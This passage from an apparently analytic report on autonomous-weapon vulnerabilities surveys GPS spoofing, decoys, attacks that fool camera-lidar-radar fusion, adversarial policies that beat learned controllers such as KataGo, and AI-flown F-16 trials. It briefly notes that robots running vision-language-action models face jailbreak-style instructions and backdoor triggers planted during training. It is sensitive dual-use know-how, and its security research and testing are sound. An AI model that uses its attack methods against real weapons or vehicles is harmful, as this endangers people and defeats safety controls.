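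*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) explains that civil GPS is open to spoofing because its signals carry no proof of where they came from. Military signals are encrypted, which makes them much harder to forge, although FlightGlobal went too far in 2012 when it described them as "spoof-proof". Encryption does not prevent jamming.

A weapon that detects the loss of satellite signals can fall back on its motion sensors, which estimate position by adding up measured accelerations. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*, so a hypothetical error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put the weapon 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. A spoofed weapon may not switch to its motion sensors, because it still receives satellite signals that appear valid.

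A spoofed position can send a munition to the wrong place. It can also undermine the geographic limits usually placed on an autonomous weapon's attacks, because the weapon could leave its permitted area while its software still calculates that it is inside. Spoofing can therefore contribute to an unintended engagement even if the target-recognition software makes no mistake.

### The 2012 drone demonstration

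In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and a team of students showed that GPS spoofing could steer a drone off course, in a test at White Sands, New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. They repeatedly took over the navigation of a hovering drone from about a kilometre away, according to UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012). The university called this the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing a drone in this way was feasible. The attack was spoofing rather than takeover because it changed the drone's estimate of its own position without interfering with the operator's command link.

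The target was a small unmanned helicopter that relied on civil GPS. Humphreys told Congress the next month that a drone could be hijacked "from miles away", which went beyond the published test. The team planned a trial at 10 kilometres against a moving drone, but it was still a year away. Humphreys was more measured in written testimony (Humphreys 2012, *Taking It to the House*). Humphreys wrote that building such a spoofer was beyond the average person but getting easier, and that no defence was foolproof but affordable ones would make spoofing much harder. The testimony recommended requiring these defences on civil drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kilograms).

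People often connect the demonstration with an incident in late 2011, when a US military drone disappeared over Iran and turned up intact in Iranian hands a week later. Iran claimed to have brought it down by spoofing. That claim was unproven according to the university's account, and it remains so. A fault that caused the drone to land could also explain why it was intact, and no public flight data show which explanation is correct.

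### What airliners have recorded

Armies seldom publish how often jamming affects them, so the best measurements come from civil aviation. Airliners broadcast a code from 0 to 11 for the quality of their position. A code of 11 means the position is accurate to within 7.5 metres, and 0 means it could be wrong by more than 20 nautical miles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad. It infers possible jamming when several aircraft in one area broadcast bad codes after a long enough period of good ones. This method works well for jamming, but an aircraft whose receiver is fully taken over by false signals might keep broadcasting a good code.

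Published totals for jamming and spoofing incidents differ widely. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, according to *Aviation Week* reporting relayed in *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) by RNTF, a US foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data with more than 430,000 incidents of jamming and spoofing in 2024. Most of the gap probably comes from how incidents are counted, since crews report only a small fraction of them. According to slides from a workshop held by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency (2026), pilots reported 2.6% to 8.1% of detected events between December 2025 and May 2026, or one in every 12 to 38. RNTF's article estimates that there are 50 spoofing events for every report, which would turn EASA's 6,000 incidents into 300,000.

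IATA, the airlines' trade association, received 67% more reports of jamming and 193% more reports of spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Part of that rise could reflect crews becoming more willing to report. But much of the rise is real, because IATA's in-flight data, which don't depend on reports, also show an increase. They show 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up 90% from 31 in 2022, according to Telangana Today.

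Chen notes in *IATA Sees Upward Trend In GPS Jamming, Spoofing* that most reports of GPS jamming and spoofing come from Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Interference near Russia began well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events in Russia from 2016 onwards, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. More recently, six European states told ICAO that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025). In the same piece, Humphreys says that much of the Russian activity is tied directly to the war, but that interference from Kaliningrad or the Estonian border, far from the front, is more likely to be offensive.

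Attributing a particular incident usually requires inference. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) reports that interference affected Dutch aviation on 9 November and attributes it to a Russian ship, though the headline qualifies this with "likely". Later that month, interference spread over Stockholm. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports that a Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while an analyst traced the interference to a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off. The two explanations are compatible, but neither is proven. The interference itself is not in doubt, because aircraft recorded it.

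### Jamming and decoys in combat

Airline data describe the signals that a weapon would meet, but not how often it would miss, and public figures on miss rates are rare. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research institute, testified to Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided US artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. Excalibur uses the encrypted military signal, so encryption alone did not protect it. Hit rates also depend on the crews, the targets and the accuracy of the coordinates, so jamming may not explain the whole fall.

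Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They gave the figure while discussing Russian electronic warfare, but it covers losses from every cause. It also predates the widespread use of onboard target recognition. Neither this estimate nor Patt's figures are about autonomous weapons, since a person enters the coordinates that Excalibur flies to and people flew nearly all the drones.

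Decoys put a false object in the scene without altering the signal. In August 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Ukrainian forces had used wooden replicas of US rocket launchers to draw at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Its sources were Ukrainian officials, who had strong reason to publicise a success. According to the report, Russian drones spotted the replicas and relayed their locations, so the replicas apparently fooled people looking at video. Ukraine's air force reports that Russia also uses decoys, sending cheap imitation drones alongside its attack drones to exhaust air defences.

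A weapon with a fairly good classifier can still waste much of its ammunition on decoys. Suppose an army hides 10 real launchers among 30 replicas, and the weapon's software classifies 90% of the real launchers and 30% of the replicas as targets. It would attack 9 real launchers and 9 replicas, wasting half of its munitions even though it recognised most of the replicas. Accuracy in a test with few decoys is therefore weak evidence of how the weapon would perform against an opponent who builds many.

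### From radio signals to onboard recognition

CSIS calls the need for a constant link to an operator the critical weakness of today's drones. It says that when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, a drone usually falls from the sky or drifts off course. This matters in Ukraine, where CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. A drone with software that recognises targets can finish an attack after the link fails, and one with software that compares the ground below with stored images can navigate without satellites.

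Autonomous guidance replaces a dependence on radio with a dependence on the perception system. A drone that needs no signal can't be jammed, but it can fail because of smoke, snow, a change in the target's appearance, or a landscape that no longer matches its stored images. These failures may also be harder to notice, because a jammed receiver usually reports a lost signal, whereas a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong identification. If jamming has already cut the link, the operator who might have seen the mistake can no longer call off the attack.

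CSIS supports the general direction of this shift, but nobody has published hit rates for drones with and without onboard recognition under the same jamming. That comparison would show how much onboard recognition helps. It would also need to count mistaken hits, because a drone that completes more attacks has more chances to hit the wrong thing.

### The case for several sensors

An obvious remedy is to add sensors of different kinds. Paint can change how a vehicle looks to a camera without changing its radar echo. A wooden decoy launcher may look real in daylight but lack the heat of a running engine. The argument is that if an opponent fools only some of the sensors, a good fusion rule can rely on the others.

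This argument needs the sensors' errors to be independent, the fusion rule to notice disagreement, and the system to have a safe response when it does. An invented example shows how much depends on independence. Suppose that an attack fools each of two sensors 10% of the time. The chance that it fools both is

P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first is)

Suppose two sensors each fail in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the second sensor fails in half of the cases where the first does, both fail together in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference, because the second sensor still fails in 10% of all cases.

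Whether an opponent must fool both sensors depends on the fusion rule and the opponent's aim. A cautious designer might let a weapon attack only when both sensors report a target. The opponent must then fool both to create a false target, but only one to hide a real target. The chance of fooling at least one is 19% if the errors are independent and 15% in the dependent case. If the weapon instead attacks when either sensor reports a target, fooling one is enough to create a false target, but hiding a real one requires fooling both. With two sensors, then, choosing a rule that reduces one kind of error increases the other. A majority vote among three independent sensors would put the chance of each error at 2.8%, but a third sensor adds weight and cost, and the sensors' independence would also need testing.

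### Whether the errors are independent

Ordinary conditions can make sensors fail together. Thick smoke, for example, may affect both a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker has reason to cause such joint failures deliberately. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the belief that nobody could attack all of a self-driving car's sensors at once. They designed objects whose shape misled both camera and lidar, and tried them on the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.

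Objects designed with full knowledge of the software escaped detection in over 90% of cases, across three types of object and 100 recorded road scenes for each. An object designed for one fusion algorithm also worked against another about 75% of the time. The physical evidence is more limited. A real lidar on a vehicle missed the object in 107 of 108 frames, but the team tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where the object escaped detection by both at 85% to 90% of the 20 positions. In a driving simulator, the car hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none.

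The study shows that camera and lidar errors can be deliberately made to coincide, but it does not estimate how often they would coincide otherwise. *CDUPatch* tested a printed pattern against visible-light and infrared detectors, which use a pair of sensors more common on weapons. Its results suggest that errors in these detectors can also be made to coincide, though the physical evidence is weaker.

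Few published studies examine coordinated attacks on several sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a systematisation of knowledge, classified 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on self-driving perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only 15 included real-world tests, and only seven dealt with sensor fusion. Some of those seven attacked a single sensor, but one, by Zhu and colleagues (2024), used objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar simultaneously. Khan and colleagues attribute part of the shortage of multi-sensor studies to the additional equipment and wider expertise they require. There may therefore be few results because few researchers have attempted such attacks.

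### Whether the fusion rule notices

A simple weighted average combines readings without testing whether they agree. In the earlier example, a radar reading of 1,000 metres (give or take 10) and a camera reading of 1,030 (give or take 20) gave a fused range of 1,006. If a spoofed radar instead reports 1,200 metres with the same stated error, the fused range rises to 1,166, because the radar still gets 80% of the weight.

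Designers therefore often add a check for outliers. A common version divides the squared difference between two measurements by the sum of their squared errors, and raises a flag when the result exceeds about 3.84:

honest radar: (1,000 − 1,030)² / (10² + 20²) = 1.8

spoofed radar: (1,200 − 1,030)² / (10² + 20²) = 57.8

The check would easily catch the spoofed radar, but it only shows that the two sensors disagree. The software still has to determine which one to rely on.

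Shen and colleagues found a case in which this decision goes wrong. They studied the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, which combines satellite navigation, motion sensors and lidar. They first calculated the furthest that GPS spoofing could move the estimated position at each moment of a recorded drive. Fusion clearly gave some protection, because in 71% of cases the maximum was less than 50 centimetres, and leaving the road would take more than 90.

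In a few cases, however, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. This happened when sensor noise or software errors had already increased the uncertainty in the system's position estimate. When uncertainty is high, the system gives a new measurement more weight and tolerates a larger discrepancy before rejecting it. The false position could then pull the estimate so far off that the software treated readings from the uncompromised sensors as outliers and rejected them instead.

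The team then tested an attack that exploited these periods on six recorded drives. Given two minutes, it could push the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and into oncoming traffic in at least 91%. Those rates assume the best settings for each drive. With settings chosen beforehand, the average rates were 84% and 81%. The attacker also had to follow the car and track its position accurately, which would be much harder with a munition in flight.

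False data can also pass a cross-check between sensors by agreeing with the other sensor. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested lidar spoofing against eight perception algorithms, five of which fused lidar with a camera. Spoofing that ignored the camera image succeeded less than 1% of the time against some of the fusion algorithms. When the false lidar data were consistent with the camera image, all eight algorithms were significantly vulnerable. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so it is little help in detecting a false distance. The attacker needed to know the rough position of a real object but nothing about the software.

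Fusion stopped a crude attack that had worked against lidar alone. That result deserves as much attention as the alarming one, because an opponent who doesn't know what the other sensors detect may be unable to do better. Most of the study's more than 75 million attack scenarios were computed, so the success rates don't account for the difficulty of producing the false data outdoors.

### When one sensor outweighs the others

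Many newer fusion systems turn each sensor's data into an internal description, merge the descriptions inside a neural network and produce a single list of objects. Because these systems never compare separate results from each sensor, an error in one sensor can corrupt the merged description without showing up as a mismatch between sensors.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked only the camera in six systems that combined camera and lidar. Patterns placed on an object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, even though lidar is the more useful of the two sensors for locating objects in three dimensions. In two of the systems, a pattern elsewhere in the scene also hid nearby objects, and mAP, the overall detection score, fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The effect depended on the system's design. In one example, a pattern on the road stopped one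 system from detecting objects near it but did not affect another.

The evidence on camera-radar fusion is newer. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in recorded road data and measured the effect on five fusion models. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the table shows how their mAP changed at the strongest level of each disturbance.

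| Sensor | Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Motion blur | 0.363 to 0.272 (−25%) | 0.473 to 0.354 (−25%) |
| Camera | Lens distortion | 0.363 to 0.270 (−26%) | 0.473 to 0.366 (−23%) |
| Radar | False distances | 0.380 to 0.365 (−4%) | 0.575 to 0.530 (−8%) |
| Radar | Missing points | 0.380 to 0.370 (−3%) | 0.575 to 0.559 (−3%) |
| Radar | Added false points | 0.380 to 0.372 (−2%) | 0.575 to 0.537 (−7%) |

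The camera results may understate the damage, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images and the dataset has six cameras around the car. Most of the strong disturbances left each model at nearly the same score, about 0.27 for RADIANT and 0.35 for CRN, as one would expect if the front camera became useless while the other five kept working. The percentages for the camera and radar tests are only roughly comparable, because the undisturbed models start from different scores in the two tests.

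Radar disturbances did little harm partly because the models make little use of radar. They typically find objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match. This filters out false radar points, but it also prevents the radar from recovering objects that the camera has missed.

The other three models estimate distances, and their performance fell more. Zhou and colleagues report that a medium level of blur increased error by up to about 391% in the worst of the three and increased average error by 111% in another. The disturbances resembled dust, vibration or a bad lens rather than patterns calculated to fool the model, so the results apply as much to ordinary wear as to attack.

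Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that sensor fusion can amplify the effects of an attack. To demonstrate amplification, an experiment would have to show that the fused system performs worse than the unattacked sensor would alone. A drop in the fused system's score is not enough, because the system may still outperform that sensor.

### Whether there is a safe response

If the system does notice a conflict, Zhou and colleagues recommend "graceful failover", which means continuing with the sensors that still seem reliable. Airliners provide a working example. During the November 2026 interference, a Finnair flight broke off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, and climbed, according to Katola. It then changed runway and landed on time. The flight had trained pilots, support from air traffic controllers and enough fuel for a second attempt.

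Interference can continue to affect navigation after an aircraft leaves the affected area. The ICAO slides include an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that first encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, and describe the effect on their navigation as persistent. To respond safely, a system therefore needs a way to decide when to trust a sensor again, as well as when to stop trusting it.

A self-driving car can brake when its sensors disagree, although Cao and colleagues point out that a car behind may hit it. For a loitering munition over a battlefield, breaking off the attack is usually safest for anyone nearby, but the opponent succeeds because the target survives. A missile-defence system has no harmless option when two sensors disagree about whether a missile is approaching the ship, since holding fire could kill the crew and firing could destroy an airliner. Asking an operator helps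 only if the link still works and the operator has time to answer.

Sensor fusion can change the effect of an attack without defeating it. If an opponent makes the sensors disagree and the weapon withdraws, the weapon fails to engage a valid target instead of engaging something it shouldn't. Many commanders and lawyers would accept that outcome, but a test of the defence has to count missed targets as well as unintended engagements.

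### From cars to weapons

Research on cars shows that adding sensors does not necessarily make a system secure, since researchers have found several multi-sensor designs that remain vulnerable, but it does not provide a failure rate for any weapon. Khan and colleagues left drones out of their survey because drones often have different and sometimes simpler perception and navigation systems. A small attack drone may carry only one camera, leaving no second view of the target to compare. It may still fuse satellite navigation with motion sensors, so the Apollo positioning study is more relevant to it than most of the work on cameras and lidar.

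Errors also have different consequences for cars and weapons. A position error of 2 metres can put a car in the wrong lane, but it might not matter to a munition that uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight. Most published attacks on fusion hide an obstacle so that a car fails to brake, and the closest equivalent for a weapon is a missed target. Attacks that create a false object are more relevant to a weapon firing when it should not, but the evidence for them is weaker.

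Khan and colleagues inserted matching camera and lidar data for a nonexistent pedestrian into a recorded road scene. The software reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car. They conclude that consistent false data can defeat sensor fusion. However, they describe the software, PointPillars, as a fusion model, while Hallyburton and colleagues list it among algorithms that use only lidar. Unless Khan and colleagues modified it to take in images, the false camera data cannot have affected the result. The experiment was also entirely digital. It shows that perception software can accept well-made false data, but it adds little evidence about fusion.

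Fooling one component may not make the whole system fail. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time, yet had no effect on the car once tracking, planning and control were included. The crashes in Cao and colleagues' simulator show that an attack can also make the whole system fail. The missing evidence for weapons is how often all the sensors, running together, fail jointly when an opponent is trying to fool them. No armed force appears to have published a measured rate for a fielded system.

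## Attacks on learned control policies

A weapon can perceive its surroundings accurately and still respond badly, because its control policy determines the response. A learned policy is trained through practice, usually in a simulator, and may have weaknesses that nobody planted and that ordinary trials do not reveal.

### How practice produces a policy

A policy *π* takes a state *s*, which describes the current situation, and returns an action *a*. For a drone chasing another aircraft, *s* might contain both aircraft's positions and speeds, and *a* might be a turn and a throttle setting. Some policies always return the same action for the same state, while others assign each action a probability and draw one at random according to those probabilities.

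In reinforcement learning, the software starts with a nearly random policy, tries it out and receives a numerical reward *r* after each step. It then adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

The number *γ* is usually slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. Nobody tells the software the right action for each state. It learns only from situations that come up in training, so a bad response to any other situation doesn't lower the reward it is trained on.

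Developers often train policies for contests through self-play, in which a policy practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. Both sides improve, but the policy mostly meets opponents that play as it does.

An attacker can exploit a learned policy by altering what it observes, so that it responds sensibly to a false situation, or by behaving in an unusual way that the policy handles badly even though its observations are accurate. Better sensors could help against the first kind of attack but not the second.

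### Altered observations

Early experiments used adversarial images against policies that had learned to play video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play four Atari games using three algorithms, then altered the screen images that the best policies received during play. In many cases, the score fell by half or more after a change so small that it would disappear in an ordinary 8-bit image. An 8-bit camera could not pass on such a change, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer.

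Large changes to a few pixels did the most damage for the same total amount of alteration. In Pong, one such change added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Attacks that Huang and colleagues designed on a separately trained policy also worked, though less well. Policies trained with DQN were easier to disrupt than those trained with the other algorithms.

An attacker can succeed by altering only a few frames. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested four policies on the game Breakout. Changing 0.01% of the input significantly lowered the scores of all four, and altering 1% of frames completely defeated the DQN policy. A tracker can recover from a few bad detections, but a game policy may lose the point through one wrong move as the ball arrives. An average error rate per frame can therefore understate the danger.

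Training a policy to withstand one kind of altered input can make it more vulnerable to another. According to *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), Atari policies trained to withstand imperceptible changes became more sensitive to smoother changes spread across the image.

### Opponents that behave strangely

An attacker can rarely edit another machine's inputs, but can always choose how to move. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether movement alone was enough for an attack, using simulated robots in four contests, including sumo, a penalty shoot-out and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The policies under attack had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The simulator gave them the exact positions of both robots' joints, so they did not rely on image recognition.

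The team froze each victim policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much easier because the victim becomes part of a fixed environment, where ordinary reinforcement learning can find a policy that beats it. The attack is black-box because the attacker needed to see only the victim's actions.

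In the running game, a normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the adversarial blocker's success. Another test hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's true position with a typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games but did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78%. Accurate information about the blocker, which helped the runner in normal games, hurt it against the adversarial blocker.

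The attack did not work well against every victim. In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is easier to attack when it observes more numbers that the opponent controls (24 for the humanoids, 15 for the four-legged robots). That is plausible, but the robots also had different bodies, which could explain the difference.

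Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first, but it did so by tripping the runner. Retraining may therefore have removed the original confusion and left a more ordinary physical weakness.

### The Go experiments

These simulated robots were not especially good at running or wrestling, so they might have failed for lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the best freely available program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any human. KataGo receives the exact board position and searches through possible continuations before each move. It also learned by self-play, which in idealised forms provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

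The first adversary exploited a scoring rule and worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. A hand-written rule stopped it in all 1,000 test games. The team then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo misjudged until it was too late to save the stones. When KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

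Amateur players beat the adversary easily, so it had not become good at Go. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a losing game, sometimes until one move before its ring of stones was captured.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot and also beat Leela Zero. The weakness was therefore more general than the adversary's results against the other two programs suggested.

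In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences against new attacks:

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
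|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Training on ring positions | A trick with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
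| A different type of neural network | An adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences made the program secure, but the nine rounds of retraining helped. The defended program almost always beat the separately trained adversary when it was given more search. The last adversary in the series, which had trained for longer, still won often, with about a quarter of the computing power used for the defender.

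Training the program to withstand known attacks took little computing compared with finding them, which took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. But each defence covered only the attacks used in training and did not protect against the next variation, even when a human player would barely notice the difference. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of varied attacks might eventually produce a secure program.

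Later researchers have extended these attacks to other games and begun using them as a measurement. The quantity they want is a policy's exploitability. In a balanced game, where two perfect players would each win half the time, it is

exploitability = (win rate of the best possible opponent) − 50%

Nobody can compute the best possible opponent in a large game, so researchers train an opponent and use its results to set a lower bound on a policy's exploitability. If the opponent wins 90% of games, exploitability is at least 40 points, but a failed attempt to train such an opponent proves little. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures policies this way, holding each one fixed while training an opponent until the opponent stops improving.

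The new measure can give very different results from an ordinary tournament. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against a trained exploiter. The exact gap is uncertain because it comes from one training run per defence. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested an adversary that removes some of an agent's available actions. In the largest poker variant, well-chosen removals gave the adversary 4.8 times the advantage of random ones, and the agents did not recover with more training. The games were small, with at most 5,531 states.

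Finding weaknesses is also getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to search, without training an adversary, for situations that a policy handles badly. Both testers and attackers could benefit from this method.

### Driving and robots

In a closed-loop test, each action affects the next input. If a car's policy steers slightly wrong, the next camera image shows the road from a slightly wrong position. The error may then grow, or the policy may correct it using the new image. Results on single images can therefore overstate or understate the danger.

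*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests of two published driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a driving simulator. It simulated three kinds of camera interference (blur, coloured distortion and false objects) and left the other sensors alone. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

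Without interference, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. Constant blur reduced their scores to 0.1 and 1.5. When the blur affected about two of the 20 frames each second, they scored 36 and 70. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits its actions, which probably softened the effect but also made it too slow to finish the route under normal conditions.

The results for distortion and false objects are much less consistent. Transfuser scored 13 under one mild distortion and 100 under a stronger one. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its nine distorted conditions, which is better than it did with no interference. Many of the scores are exactly 60, 36 or 21.6, which are what a car gets for finishing the route after hitting one, two or three vehicles. Each score therefore probably comes from a single run on a single 1.1-kilometre route. The experiment shows that heavy, continuous blur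 can severely impair a driving policy even when its other sensors work, but it is weak evidence about how often subtler interference would do so.

Some newer robots use a single vision-language-action model for perception, interpreting orders and control. The model takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers relevant to machines that act in the physical world, lists dangers including instructions worded to get around a robot's safety rules and hidden triggers planted during training that later produce harmful actions. Attackers can therefore target these models through their instructions, which they can't do with an Atari policy because it takes none.

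Li and colleagues argue that each new capability brings new risk. New capabilities do increase the number of possible attacks, but they don't necessarily make each attack more likely to succeed. Settling this for robots would take closed-loop trials, not just a list of threats. The attackers would need to target the particular model, and the testers would need to count both failed tasks and harmful actions.

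### AI-flown fighter aircraft

The most detailed public record of a military control policy comes from the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its work on the aircraft involved extensive reinforcement learning. In December 2022, machine-learning agents controlled the flight path of a fighter for the first time, according to DefenseScoop (2024). DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that these first flights used simulated opponents and weapons, and that the aircraft's behaviour differed in some ways from the simulations.

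The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the programme. They updated the flight controls overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

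Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, though Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before allowing head-on attacks. According to The Air Current, the aircraft also has a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft safe.

These protections address crashes and collisions. They might not reveal that an opponent had lured the policy into a losing position, because an aircraft can lose a dogfight while staying within every safety limit.

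More recent flights have tested AI on harder tasks. The Aviationist (2026) describes work on software for evading missiles. In April 2026, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). An agent that relies on a real sensor can fail through bad perception as well as bad control. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was also flying F-16s converted from the ordinary fleet, with pilots on board who can take back control by flipping a switch. James Valpiani, the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in war and how far people can trust it.

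Neither Kohler's account of the dogfights nor DARPA's account of the 2026 flights mentions any attempt to train an opponent to exploit the AI pilot. Such a test may still have taken place, since armed forces would have good reason to keep it secret. But these trials provide no public evidence of a successful attack on a weapon's policy, or of resistance to one. The argument that weapons are vulnerable has to rely on evidence from games, simulated robots and simulated cars.

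### What carries over to weapons

The civilian results strongly support the conclusion that a policy's skill against ordinary opponents does not measure its resistance to a determined one. This held for simulated wrestlers, a superhuman Go program and agents in a card game. Even if the X-62A had beaten every human pilot it faced, that would not show that its policy was hard to exploit. Only opponents who set out to beat that particular policy can provide much evidence of that.

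How easily an enemy could find a weakness is less certain. The Go attackers ran KataGo's network as often as they liked, and the robot attackers practised for millions of steps against a frozen victim. To do the same, an enemy would need the weapon's software or a close imitation of it. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, which is sensible but leaves an attacker a fixed target to study. Frequent updates like those on the X-62A would make the target harder to study, but each update would weaken the evidence from earlier safety tests.

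These attacks should be harder to carry out in the physical world. A Go adversary can play any legal move and lose thousands of practice games without harm, while a pilot has to obey aerodynamics and might not survive a failed maneuver. In the sumo contests, the adversary did much worse against two of the three victims when it had to stay upright, which suggests that physical constraints matter. Attacks developed in a simulator may also fail in the air, because the simulator never exactly matches the aircraft.

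In nearly all of these experiments the policy loses, which for a weapon would usually mean a missed target. None shows an opponent steering a policy into attacking a bystander. If separate software selects the target, a fault in the steering policy would mostly cause misses, although a munition that misses can still kill people nearby. If a single model learned both to select targets and to steer towards them, mistakes in its control could also lead it to attack the wrong people.

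## Takeover through links, software and suppliers

In a takeover, an opponent controls the weapon, though every part of it may still work correctly. An opponent who exploits a weak control policy instead makes the weapon carry out its owner's instructions badly, without giving it any orders. Takeover can also change what the weapon treats as a target. Someone trying to deceive a sensor has to present something that the software will accept as a target, while someone who can rewrite the target list can add other objects to it, such as buses.

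The fact that a weapon resists deception is therefore poor evidence that it resists takeover. Its perception system could reject every decoy and false signal and still guide the weapon to a target chosen by an intruder.

### Where control can be lost

| Route | How an opponent could gain control | Which weapons it could affect |
|---|---|---|
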